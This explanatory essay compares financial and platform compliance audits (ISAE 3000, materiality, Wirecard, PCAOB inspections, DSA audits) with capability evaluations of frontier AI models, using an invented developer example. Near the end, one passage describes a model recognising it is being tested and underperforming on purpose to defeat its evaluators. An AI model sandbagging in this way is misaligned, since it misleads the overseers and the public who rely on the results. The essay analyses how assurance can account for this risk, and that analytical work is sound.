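# Compliance audits and capability evaluations as external assurance for AI

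## What an audit opinion says and what a capability evaluation measures

In external assurance for artificial intelligence, outsiders check AI developers and their models on behalf of the governments, business customers, insurers and members of the public who depend on them but cannot do the checking themselves. It takes two main forms. In a compliance audit, an independent party judges whether an organisation met stated obligations, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own published policy. In a capability evaluation, testers measure what a model can do, usually in a field where the ability itself is dangerous, such as cyber attack or biology.

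An auditor forms an opinion about conduct, while an evaluator measures an AI system. Accountants worked out detailed rules for the auditor's kind of work long ago, but the rules for evaluations are much newer. In January 2026, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

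### The parts of an assurance engagement

A compliance audit is a type of what accountants call an assurance engagement, in which an independent party gathers evidence about a subject, judges it against criteria and reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the international rules for engagements on subjects other than past financial statements. The board lists five elements of an assurance engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

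The responsible party, normally the developer in AI, answers for whatever is being examined, and the practitioner examines it. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to read the report and act on it. *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, says at least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, though a company's board can count as the user of a report on its own managers. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or a user. The responsible party can hire the practitioner, though, and much of the argument about auditors' independence stems from this arrangement.

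The subject matter can be almost anything that different people could measure consistently. The IAASB's examples include financial performance, the capacity of a facility, the effectiveness of internal controls and compliance with regulation. A model's skill at finding software flaws is not among them, but the scheme does not exclude capability in principle, since the capacity of a facility is not a matter of compliance either. The difficulty is more likely to be in the criteria.

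Criteria are the benchmarks against which someone judges the subject, and the choice of criteria affects the result. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results with them. A law, an internal code of conduct or an agreed number of committee meetings a year can qualify, but vague expectations cannot. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. The framework can therefore serve as criteria if its promises are specific enough.

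More evidence may not make up for poor quality. As rules of thumb, the IAASB ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, direct observation above inquiry, and documents above later recollection. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, and the practitioner gives no view on whether the process will keep working afterward.

The conclusion is a nearly standard sentence. The IAASB's model for compliance work is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". This wording conveys reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. In the weaker form, limited assurance, the practitioner states only that nothing has come to light to suggest a breach. "In all material respects" allows for errors too small to affect a user's decision. The practitioner gives an adverse conclusion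 if the failure is serious and widespread, and declines to give a conclusion if the evidence is badly lacking.

### The steps of a capability evaluation

An evaluator starts from a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this stage threat modelling in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It involves identifying, analysing and quantifying potential threats, usually with experts in the relevant field. Threat modelling produces scenarios in which a particular kind of attacker does a particular kind of harm with a model's help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which staff may describe a scenario by the tasks an attacker would give the model, and then work out which "enabling capabilities" the model would need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier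 AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same order for cyber attacks. Developers map the pathways to harm, then design evaluations aimed at them and, where necessary, add safeguards.

The developer also needs a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must take further action. In biology, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), that action may be further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

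*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps for measuring a model's capabilities. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies whose ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Evaluators first write down exactly what they mean to measure, since this limits the claims they can make afterwards. Then they choose a set of tasks. They check that the tasks reflect the ability in question, that there are enough of them for statistically meaningful results, and that the best models do not already score so high that the test no longer separates them. They also check for contamination, because a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones.

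Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model in its default settings may refuse a question it could answer, or get the format wrong, and testers who just record a failure will underestimate it. Testers looking for the upper limit of a model's ability therefore adjust the prompts over successive runs and document each change, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. The opposite mistake is to fit the method so closely to the test that the score misrepresents what the model can do elsewhere.

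Evaluators often automate scoring by having a second language model mark the answers against a rubric. The International Network advises checking a sample of these marks against human judgement and watching for a drift towards whatever a machine can easily mark. A score also needs a baseline. Human experts' results on the same tasks help evaluators judge whether ten per cent correct is weak or alarming.

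The last step is to compare the result with the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as determining whether the model has any of the capabilities specified beforehand, which informs what the developer does next. The International Network's guide leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, though NIST's draft has a part on analysing and reporting them. The gap is awkward because deciding whether a percentage crosses the threshold means judging a subject against criteria, and this is the step in the evaluator's work that most resembles the auditor's.

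A capability score measures what a model can do when testers try hard to make it do it. It does not measure what the model tends to do (its propensity) or how well its protections hold up under attack, which is the subject of safeguard testing, or red-teaming. In biology, for example, a capability test might check whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, a propensity test might count how often it offers hazardous details that nobody requested, and a safeguard test might try to get forbidden answers out of the finished product. Researchers can also run a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. The results of these tests can differ widely. A capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a moderately capable one with none, and readers told that a model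 "failed the biology test" need to know whether it was unable to answer or refused to.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, promises in its safety framework that before releasing any new model, its staff will ask the model at least 100 expert-written questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens and give the results to a release committee. Larkfield also promises to add stronger safeguards before release if the model matches the median score of practising virologists.

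An auditor can work with this. The promise contains a number, an order of events and a consequence, and two auditors with the same records would probably agree on whether Larkfield kept it. (A promise to "test responsibly for biological misuse" would give them nothing to sign.) The auditor reads the test logs, the minutes and the release record. Staff asked 120 questions; the model scored 24% against a virologists' median of 45%; the committee saw the result on 3 March and the company released the model on 10 March. The auditor signs:

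> In our opinion, Larkfield complied, in all material respects, with the biological testing commitment in its safety framework for the model released on 10 March.

An outside evaluator now takes the same 120 questions. Larkfield's staff had tested the model as customers would meet it, and it refused more than half of the questions, which the staff marked as wrong. The evaluator obtains a version that does not refuse, spends three weeks on the prompts and gives the model the same literature search that the virologists had. The evaluator reports:

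> With refusals removed and a literature search available, the model answered 61% of the 120 questions correctly. The median virologist answered 45%.

Larkfield kept its promise, even though the model is well past the capability limit the promise was meant to protect. This was possible because the promise did not specify how hard to test for that capability.

An accountant could fairly reply that the fault is in the criteria, not in auditing. Under the IAASB's rules, criteria are incomplete if they leave out factors that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions, and the practitioner has to determine whether the criteria are suitable. A promise that doesn't mention elicitation arguably fails that test, and a careful auditor would object to it. But to notice the omission, the auditor has to know how much elicitation can change a score, which few people learn from reading minutes.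 The IAASB lets practitioners use an outside expert's findings, provided that the practitioners keep sole responsibility for the conclusion. Larkfield's auditor could bring in the evaluator on those terms, and the audit would then include a capability evaluation.

The bad news can also fall on the other side. In September Larkfield hurries out a smaller, cheaper model and runs its test three weeks after release. The evaluator, with the same effort as before, gets this model to 12%. The auditor still has to write:

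> In our opinion, because Larkfield released the model before testing it, Larkfield did not comply with the biological testing commitment in its safety framework.

Larkfield released the model without knowing what it could do, and releasing a stronger model as hastily might cause harm. Someone who saw only the 12% figure would miss this and be reassured.

The evaluator reports only how the model performed on particular tests, and gives no view of Larkfield's conduct. A score of 61% on written questions does not establish that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help. The developer whose policy appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the path to a catastrophe involves many elements besides the model. The 12% result means that the model did poorly with these prompts and tools, but somebody else might get more out of it. The closest equivalent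 in accountancy is probably an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports factual findings without a conclusion. To avoid confusing readers, the IAASB warns practitioners against misusing the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" in such reports.

### Early typologies and the loose use of "audit"

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, similarly divided AI assurance into compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and includes business audits, certification and accreditation. Risk assurance starts from an open-ended question about how a system works and what harm it might do, and includes impact assessments, bias audits and red-teaming. CDEI complained that people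 sometimes expected each type to do the other's job. It also considered independence essential to compliance assurance but not strictly necessary for risk assurance.

Capability evaluation fits neither family exactly. It searches for hazards, as red-teaming does, but uses a threshold fixed in advance as its standard. The relaxed view of independence also looks doubtful for the most capable models. Larkfield's own staff, for example, had good reason to be satisfied with 24%.

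*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) takes the stricter position that external audits are necessary, because internal auditors may collude with the people they check and managers may ignore unwelcome findings. It classifies audits mainly by what they examine. A governance audit covers the developer's procedures and lines of responsibility, a model audit covers the model's abilities and limits before release, and an application audit covers the products that others build on the model. Larkfield's auditor did a small part of a governance audit, and the evaluator did part of a model audit. The paper proposed that model audits assess performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, which are milder properties than those assessed today. Truthfulness, for instance, could be measured with a set of 817 questions.

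Mökander and colleagues also claimed that compliance checks alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models. One reason was that standards had yet to emerge. That reason is now weaker. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, now requires model evaluations to show validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Their other reason was that people can adapt a language model to so many uses that rules written for one sector fit it badly, and this is still true.

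The vocabulary is still unsettled. Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's "actions or properties", which covers both Larkfield's minutes and its model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also use one term for verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems, and propose AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for a mostly retrospective and punitive check on outcomes, and "assurance" for a constructive check that also covers processes. They present this distinction as borrowed from business accounting, but it fits poorly with the IAASB's usage, in which an audit of financial statements is one type of assurance engagement, and assurance engagements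 can deal with outcomes, processes or conduct.

A developer that calls its model "independently audited" may mean that someone validated claims about the model's performance and limitations, claims about governance controls, or both. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration consulted on AI accountability, commenters disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria for everything they might cover. Some warned of "audit-washing", a term that Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system. The agency's own minimum was that audits should be capable of validating both kinds of claim.

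Two questions therefore apply to any outside check on a developer. The first is which form of check supports an opinion that others can verify, meaning that a second practitioner with the same criteria and evidence would reach much the same conclusion. The second is which form finds real hazards, including those that no one thought to cover in the developer's promises.

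## The financial audit: materiality, audit risk and the Wirecard failure

People who want outsiders to audit AI developers often use the audit of company accounts as a model. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, propose an "auditor of auditors" based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Financial auditors have rules for deciding how large an error must be to matter and how hard to look for one. They have also failed badly at times. The auditors of the German payments company Wirecard, for example, spent years approving accounts that included money that did not exist.

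### How large an error matters

An auditor tries to find only the material mistakes in a company's accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) defines something as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important. This leaves a lot to judgement, and auditors usually start from a percentage of some figure in the accounts, most often profit before tax.

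The percentages used to set materiality differ between firms. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) compared the guidance that eight firms gave their staff. For listed companies and others of public interest, most of the firms allowed between 3% and 10% of profit, and 5% was the most common choice in practice. The FRC gave the example of a hypothetical company with £100 million in profit and £500 million in net assets. Based on profit, three of the firms could set materiality no higher than £5 million, while four could go up to £10 million. Based on net assets, the figure could be anywhere from £1 million to £25 million.

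So if the accounts contained an £8 million error, one auditor could sign a clean opinion while another would have to object. UK auditors disclose their materiality figure in extended reports, so readers can at least see which limit applied.

The auditor then plans the work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, which the firms' guidance put at 40% to 90% of overall materiality. The gap allows for small errors that add up and for undetected errors. With overall materiality of £5 million, for example, an auditor who chooses 60% plans to catch errors above £3 million. The auditor chooses a lower percentage for riskier companies, which means more work.

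The SEC staff accepted percentages only as a first step. They considered a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%, which its managers and auditor had judged immaterial because it was below 5%. The staff rejected this reasoning. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, raises managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. Intent can matter too, because managers who deliberately adjust the company's earnings by just under 5% presumably believe that investors would care about the difference.

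### The audit risk model

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement. This risk depends on three others. Inherent risk is the chance that a figure is materially wrong before anyone applies a control. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it.

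The PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of these risks and leaves it at that. The version in AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* multiplies them:

> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor estimates a 0.5 chance of a material error in a company's inventory and a 0.4 chance that the company's own stock counts miss it. Without an audit, there is a 0.2 chance that the published figure is wrong. To reduce this to 0.05, the auditor can miss at most a quarter of the errors that the stock counts miss. If the company had no working controls, the chance of a wrong figure would stay at 0.5, and the auditor could miss at most a tenth of the errors.

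Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor does control detection risk, by choosing stronger procedures, doing more of them or timing them better.

Auditors rarely check every item. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000, finds that they overstate the account by $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000. The auditor compares this with the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. A larger sample is more likely to be representative, but it does not help if the auditor uses the wrong procedure. Asking every customer on the books to confirm what they owe, for example, reveals nothing about sales that the company left off the books. The PCAOB calls the risk of such mistakes nonsampling risk and says that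 adequate planning, supervision and conduct of the audit can reduce it to a negligible level, but Wirecard's auditors fell well short of that.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018 (The Irish Times, *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent*, 2024). EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave Wirecard clean opinions for close to a decade. In June 2020, Wirecard disclosed that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist (The Irish Times, 2023). It filed for insolvency three days after admitting that the cash was probably missing (Compliance Week, *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*).

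Prosecutors say managers invented billions of euros in revenue and booked it mainly through three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for Wirecard. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the criminal trial, said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that this business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others stole the profits. The court has not yet reached a verdict, and the judge has proposed starting closing arguments on 19 October, according to wallstreet-online's *Urteil in Sicht*.

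The cash should have been one of the easier things to check, because an auditor can ask a bank directly whether it holds the money. But for several years EY failed to request crucial account information from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep large sums, according to The Irish Times. A review for the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud risk, not followed professional guidelines, and relied on executives' spoken assurances on several key questions. This evidence was poor by the IAASB's rules of thumb, because it came from inside the company and was often not in writing.

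Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest audit firms, in October 2019 for a special audit of press allegations about the accounts. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real, because it had not obtained the records it needed. That summer EY, which had approved the accounts for 2014 to 2018, refused to certify those for 2019, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026).

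Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duties in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000, and it barred the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. Seven more auditors gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them. People familiar with the investigation told the Financial Times that the regulator had found negligence, some of it gross, but had not established criminal intent. EY dropped its appeal in 2024, though it disagreed with some of the findings. Investors are still seeking compensation from the firm.

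The fine was small for a firm of EY's size. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl makes a similar complaint about the $745,000 fine for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He expects that competing AI auditors would likewise do the minimum government rules required, because their clients would want speed and low cost.

In the audit risk model, EY failed to keep detection risk low. Inherent risk was high because third parties in Asia supposedly handled much of the business. Control risk was also high if, as prosecutors allege, top executives were committing the fraud. When both are close to 1, audit risk almost equals detection risk, so the auditor needs the strongest evidence available. EY instead took executives' word on key questions. The parliamentary review found that EY missed warning signs, so it may have underestimated the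 risks inside Wirecard and planned too little checking. Födisch said that if EY had acted differently, the affair would have come to light more than a year earlier.

The case also shows the problem with estimating the three risks separately before multiplying them. A manager who invents revenue also has a reason to get around the controls and deceive the auditor, so one dishonest person can raise all three risks at once. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC's chief accountant warned auditors not to focus on the risk of error and overlook fraud.

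### How often inspectors find fault with ordinary audits

One scandal is poor evidence about ordinary audits. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits every year and publishes how often it found a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed the opinion without enough appropriate evidence for it. In the United States, the rate for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters. It was still 26% in 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The 2025 rates were 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. Two smaller firms had much higher rates, 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton.

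These rates measure how often an audit opinion lacked proper support, which is closer to whether a second practitioner could stand behind the opinion than to audit risk. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. An auditor can fail to check something that turns out to be true. The PCAOB also chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may well be lower.

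*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the 8% rate, because it would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier improvements had simply continued. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. All four firms' reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. The post suggests that some firms might have persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a global survey of audit regulators found slightly more listed-company audits with problems in 2025 than in 2024.

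An outsider therefore can't tell from the published rates whether the audits got better or the inspectors got more lenient. A future regulator of AI auditors would face the same suspicion if it suddenly reported fewer findings.

### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not cross a danger threshold. Inherent risk is the chance that the model does cross it. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own tests miss this, and detection risk is the chance that an outside evaluator then misses it too. The numbers that follow are invented.

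Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the model is over the threshold, and a 0.4 chance that the developer's tests miss this if it is. Then the chance that the model is over the threshold and the developer's tests miss it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. To reduce the audit risk to 0.01, the outside tests can miss at most 0.01 ÷ 0.12, or about 8%, of the models over the threshold that the developer's tests missed.

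An evaluator who copies the developer's methods is unlikely to meet this demanding standard. For example, an outsider who gave Larkfield's questions to the same refusing version of the model would have got the same low score as the company's staff. If the outsider misses 60% of what the developer missed, the audit risk is 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, about seven times the target.

Among 1,000 models with these odds, 300 cross the threshold, the developers miss 120 of those, and the outsider misses 72 of the 120. If the outsider catches all 180 that the developers caught, its tests catch 228 of the 300 dangerous models, or 76%, but only 48 of the 120 that the developers missed, or 40%. An evaluator's overall success rate can therefore be misleading, and the useful figure is its success rate on cases that the developer got wrong.

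The audit risk is a share of all models, but someone reading a clean result needs to know what share of the models that pass are dangerous. If neither side raises false alarms, 772 of the 1,000 models pass both sets of tests, and 72 of those (about 9%) are dangerous. With an evaluator who meets the 8% standard, 710 would pass and 10 of those (1.4%) would be dangerous.

### Problems with the comparison

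Materiality is hard to apply to capability evaluations because capability has no common unit like money. In accounts, errors and profit are both in pounds or euros, so an auditor can add up the errors and compare them with the profit. A capability test produces something like a percentage of correct answers, and nobody knows how much more harm a model could cause if it scored ten points higher on a virology test. A statutory definition of catastrophic risk may put a number on the harm, but it doesn't provide a way to convert test scores into harm.

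The SEC staff's qualitative factors fit better. A testing error, however small, that moves a model from above the threshold to below it resembles an accounting error that turns a loss into a profit. A developer that repeats a test until the score comes out just under the limit acts much like a company that manages its earnings.

The harm from AI may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare disasters account for most of the expected damage. The loss from bad accounts is roughly limited to what people invested in or lent to the company. Prosecutors put the damage from Wirecard at about €3 billion. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do far more damage, so an audit risk of 0.01 might be acceptable for accounts but far too high for the model.

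A stricter target soon becomes impossible to verify. In the invented example, an audit risk of 0.0001 would require the outside tests to miss fewer than one in a thousand of the dangerous models that the developer missed. To show this with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to run the tests on about 3,600 such models and catch every one. Even the 8% standard would require testing about 35 models without a miss. Researchers could train models with hidden abilities for these trials, but they would not know whether real cases were as easy to catch.

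The base rates are another problem, because the 0.3 and the 0.4 were not based on data. Auditors also rely on judgement for these inputs, but they have many comparable companies and earlier years to learn from. Frontier models are few, and each generation tends to be more capable than the last, so past results may understate the chance that the next model crosses a threshold.

If auditors have not tested a company's controls, they set the control risk at its maximum and do more checking themselves. An evaluator could likewise set both inherent risk and control risk at 1. To keep the audit risk at 0.01, the outside tests could then miss no more than 1% of dangerous models. The developer's own testing would not lower the control risk until somebody had checked it. A compliance audit could do part of that checking by establishing whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but somebody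 would still have to judge whether those tests were any good. The audit would then inform the estimate of control risk, while the capability evaluation would reduce detection risk.

The hardest problem is that the model may mislead its testers. Unlike a ledger, a model may be able to recognise when it is being tested (an ability called evaluation awareness) and do worse on purpose. This would be closer to fraud than to an ordinary error, because the same behaviour could defeat both the developer's tests and the outsider's. The 60% in the example might then approach 100%. EY could have asked the bank in Singapore, but no third party holds an independent record of what a model can do, so the evaluator has to look for other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or its behaviour in ordinary use.

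This calculation is an illustration, not an established method. Perhaps the closest published proposal is the set of four AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues, though these do not give a probability that an audit is wrong. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible for now. They also warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold.

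## The audits of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and risks to the public. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply. EU law does not require such audits of AI models, but the DSA audits are good evidence of how auditors assess compliance with a vague duty to manage risk.

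### The rules for the audits

Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits, which covered 19 services. Some obligations are as simple as giving authorities a point of contact, while others concern harm to elections or children. The detailed rules for the audits are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024).

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but must first check that the firm is independent. In particular, it should avoid a firm that has also sold it consultancy, training, help with its internal controls or a one-off test of its content moderation. It may still use the firm that audits its accounts. If several firms share an audit, each must be independent, and together they must have the required expertise. The platform must give its auditors access to its data, staff, premises and testing environments, and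 must not influence their methods or conclusions.

For each duty, the auditor concludes that compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The comments may suggest improvements but cannot cast doubt on compliance. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. This rule is severe, since a platform with 100 duties and an independent 1% chance of failing each would get a negative overall opinion about 63% of the time. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

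For every duty, the Commission requires auditors to test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about the system to assess whether the platform complied. They must also test the system itself, including its algorithms, but only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. According to the regulation's preamble, which is more demanding, methods for auditing algorithmic systems should include tests. Auditors might reproduce a platform's accuracy figures, run its recommendation system in a simulated environment, collect data from the live service or try to defeat its safeguards. Since personalised systems treat users differently, auditors should also sample from different groups of users.

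The preamble mentions chat functions based on large language models. An auditor checking whether a platform has mitigated the risks of these functions should start with the platform's own controls, and combine several methods if those controls are weak. A DSA audit could therefore include something close to a capability evaluation, but the auditor largely decides whether it does.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

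The Commission requires reasonable assurance for every conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance requires more work than limited assurance, and the auditor must state the conclusion in positive form.

For reasonable assurance, practitioners assess where material errors could arise, study the relevant controls, test any controls they intend to rely on, and gather evidence until the remaining risk is low. For limited assurance, they concentrate on areas where a material error seems likely, rely more on interviews and plausibility checks, and investigate further if something looks wrong.

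Suppose a platform must list all its advertisements in a public database. For reasonable assurance, an auditor might pick 300 advertisements at random from the billing records, look for each one in the database and compare the details. The conclusion would be:

> In our opinion, the platform complied, in all material respects, with the duty to list its advertisements.

For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the engineers, read the manual and look for only a dozen advertisements. The conclusion would be:

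> Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the platform did not comply, in all material respects, with the duty to list its advertisements.

If 5% of the advertisements were missing, a random sample of 12 would include none of the missing ones about 54% of the time, while a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some. The second conclusion could therefore be honest and still give the reader little information.

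### Criteria for an advertising repository

More work does not help if the auditor has no clear standard to judge against. Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions, neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria give results that those users can follow.

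Under the standard, auditors presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. This presumption is sound for some DSA duties but doubtful for others.

Article 39 requires a searchable public repository of advertisements. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the repository must include complete metadata, the targeting parameters and the total reach of each advertisement, but no personal data. These criteria are relevant because regulators and researchers want to know who paid to reach whom. They are fairly complete and neutral because the law sets out what the repository must contain. Two auditors with the same sample should find about the same number of missing entries, and most readers will understand what a missing entry means.

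Some judgement remains, for example about how badly a search tool can work before it no longer counts as searchable. The European Commission's (2026) decision against the social network X has separate sections on whether X's tool was searchable, whether it was reliable and whether other software could query the repository. But an auditor can investigate each of these questions by using the tool.

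### Criteria for systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 are harder to audit. They require platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. These criteria are clearly relevant, but they raise problems under the other four tests.

Quaritsch (2026) notes in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* that the DSA lists categories of systemic risk but has no general definition. This makes it uncertain whether a platform's risk assessment is complete. For example, one category is negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", and a platform could write at length about elections but still overlook how a foreign influence campaign would use its service.

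Reliability is the most obvious problem. The Commission tells auditors to compare the risk before and after a measure, but not how far the risk must fall for the measure to count as effective. If scam advertisements fell by 10%, one auditor might call the measure effective while another might not. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), auditors in the first round tended to avoid such decisions. For instance, platforms must assess risks before they launch a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. An auditor would need a view on what counts as critical to say that a platform had wrongly skipped this step. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to do an assessment.

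The audits are less neutral because auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that platforms supply and use to monitor their own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the preamble to the Commission's regulation calls for a "positive with comments" opinion. The auditor may therefore have to comment on a weak benchmark instead of failing the platform, though the regulation also requires the auditor to assess whether the platform's measures are effective.

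Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a risk process and linked risks to measures, so a reader could wrongly take a positive conclusion to mean that the risks were under control. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that these documents do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

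The first audits reflect the difference between the two kinds of duty. According to KPMG, 22% of the conclusions on the basic duty to maintain an advertising repository were negative and 56% were positive with comments. On the risk duties, only the platform X received any negative conclusions. In the second round, 80% of conclusions on the repository duty were positive without comment, compared with 30% on risk mitigation. Another 43% of the mitigation conclusions were positive with comments and 9% were negative, while in 17% of cases the auditor could not reach a conclusion. On the duty to keep supporting documents, a much clearer part of the risk rules, 87% of conclusions were positive without comment.

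Regulators can make vague criteria more precise. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, recommending that platforms turn off location tracking for minors by default and stop relying on users' own statements of their age. The guidelines are not binding, but in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expected them to influence the next audits. Scott and Jahangir report that by the third round, most companies were comparing their child protection with the guidelines.

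*The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that X argued the DSA could not be enforced without more guidelines, and that the Commission replied it was enforceable as it stood. The Commission's position and the auditors' caution can both be reasonable, because a regulator has the authority to interpret an open-ended law and defend its interpretation in court, while an auditor doesn't and needs to know the standard beforehand.

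### The same tests for catastrophic AI risk

A legal duty for AI developers to "assess and mitigate catastrophic risk" would be at least as hard to audit as the Digital Services Act's duty on systemic risk.

It would be relevant to almost everyone, but incomplete unless it stated which harms counted and whether it covered models that the developer used only internally. Its reliability would be poor because two competent testers can get very different scores from the same model, as the Larkfield example showed. An auditor also couldn't easily compare the risk before and after a safeguard. A platform's auditor can count scam advertisements in both periods, but catastrophes are too rare for that, and a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

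Neutrality would depend on who set the danger thresholds, since a developer would have an interest in setting them high. Many readers would also take "complied with the duty to mitigate catastrophic risk" to mean that the model was safe, which the auditor could not responsibly claim.

The law could instead split the duty into specific steps. The developer might have to test each new model before release with its refusals removed, give testers a minimum computing budget and show the results to the board. Two auditors would probably agree on whether it had done these things. But a longer list of steps makes the criteria more reliable, not necessarily complete, because the steps may not test for the next dangerous ability. A developer could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The broad duty covers that case, but an auditor would struggle to give an opinion on whether the developer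 had met it.

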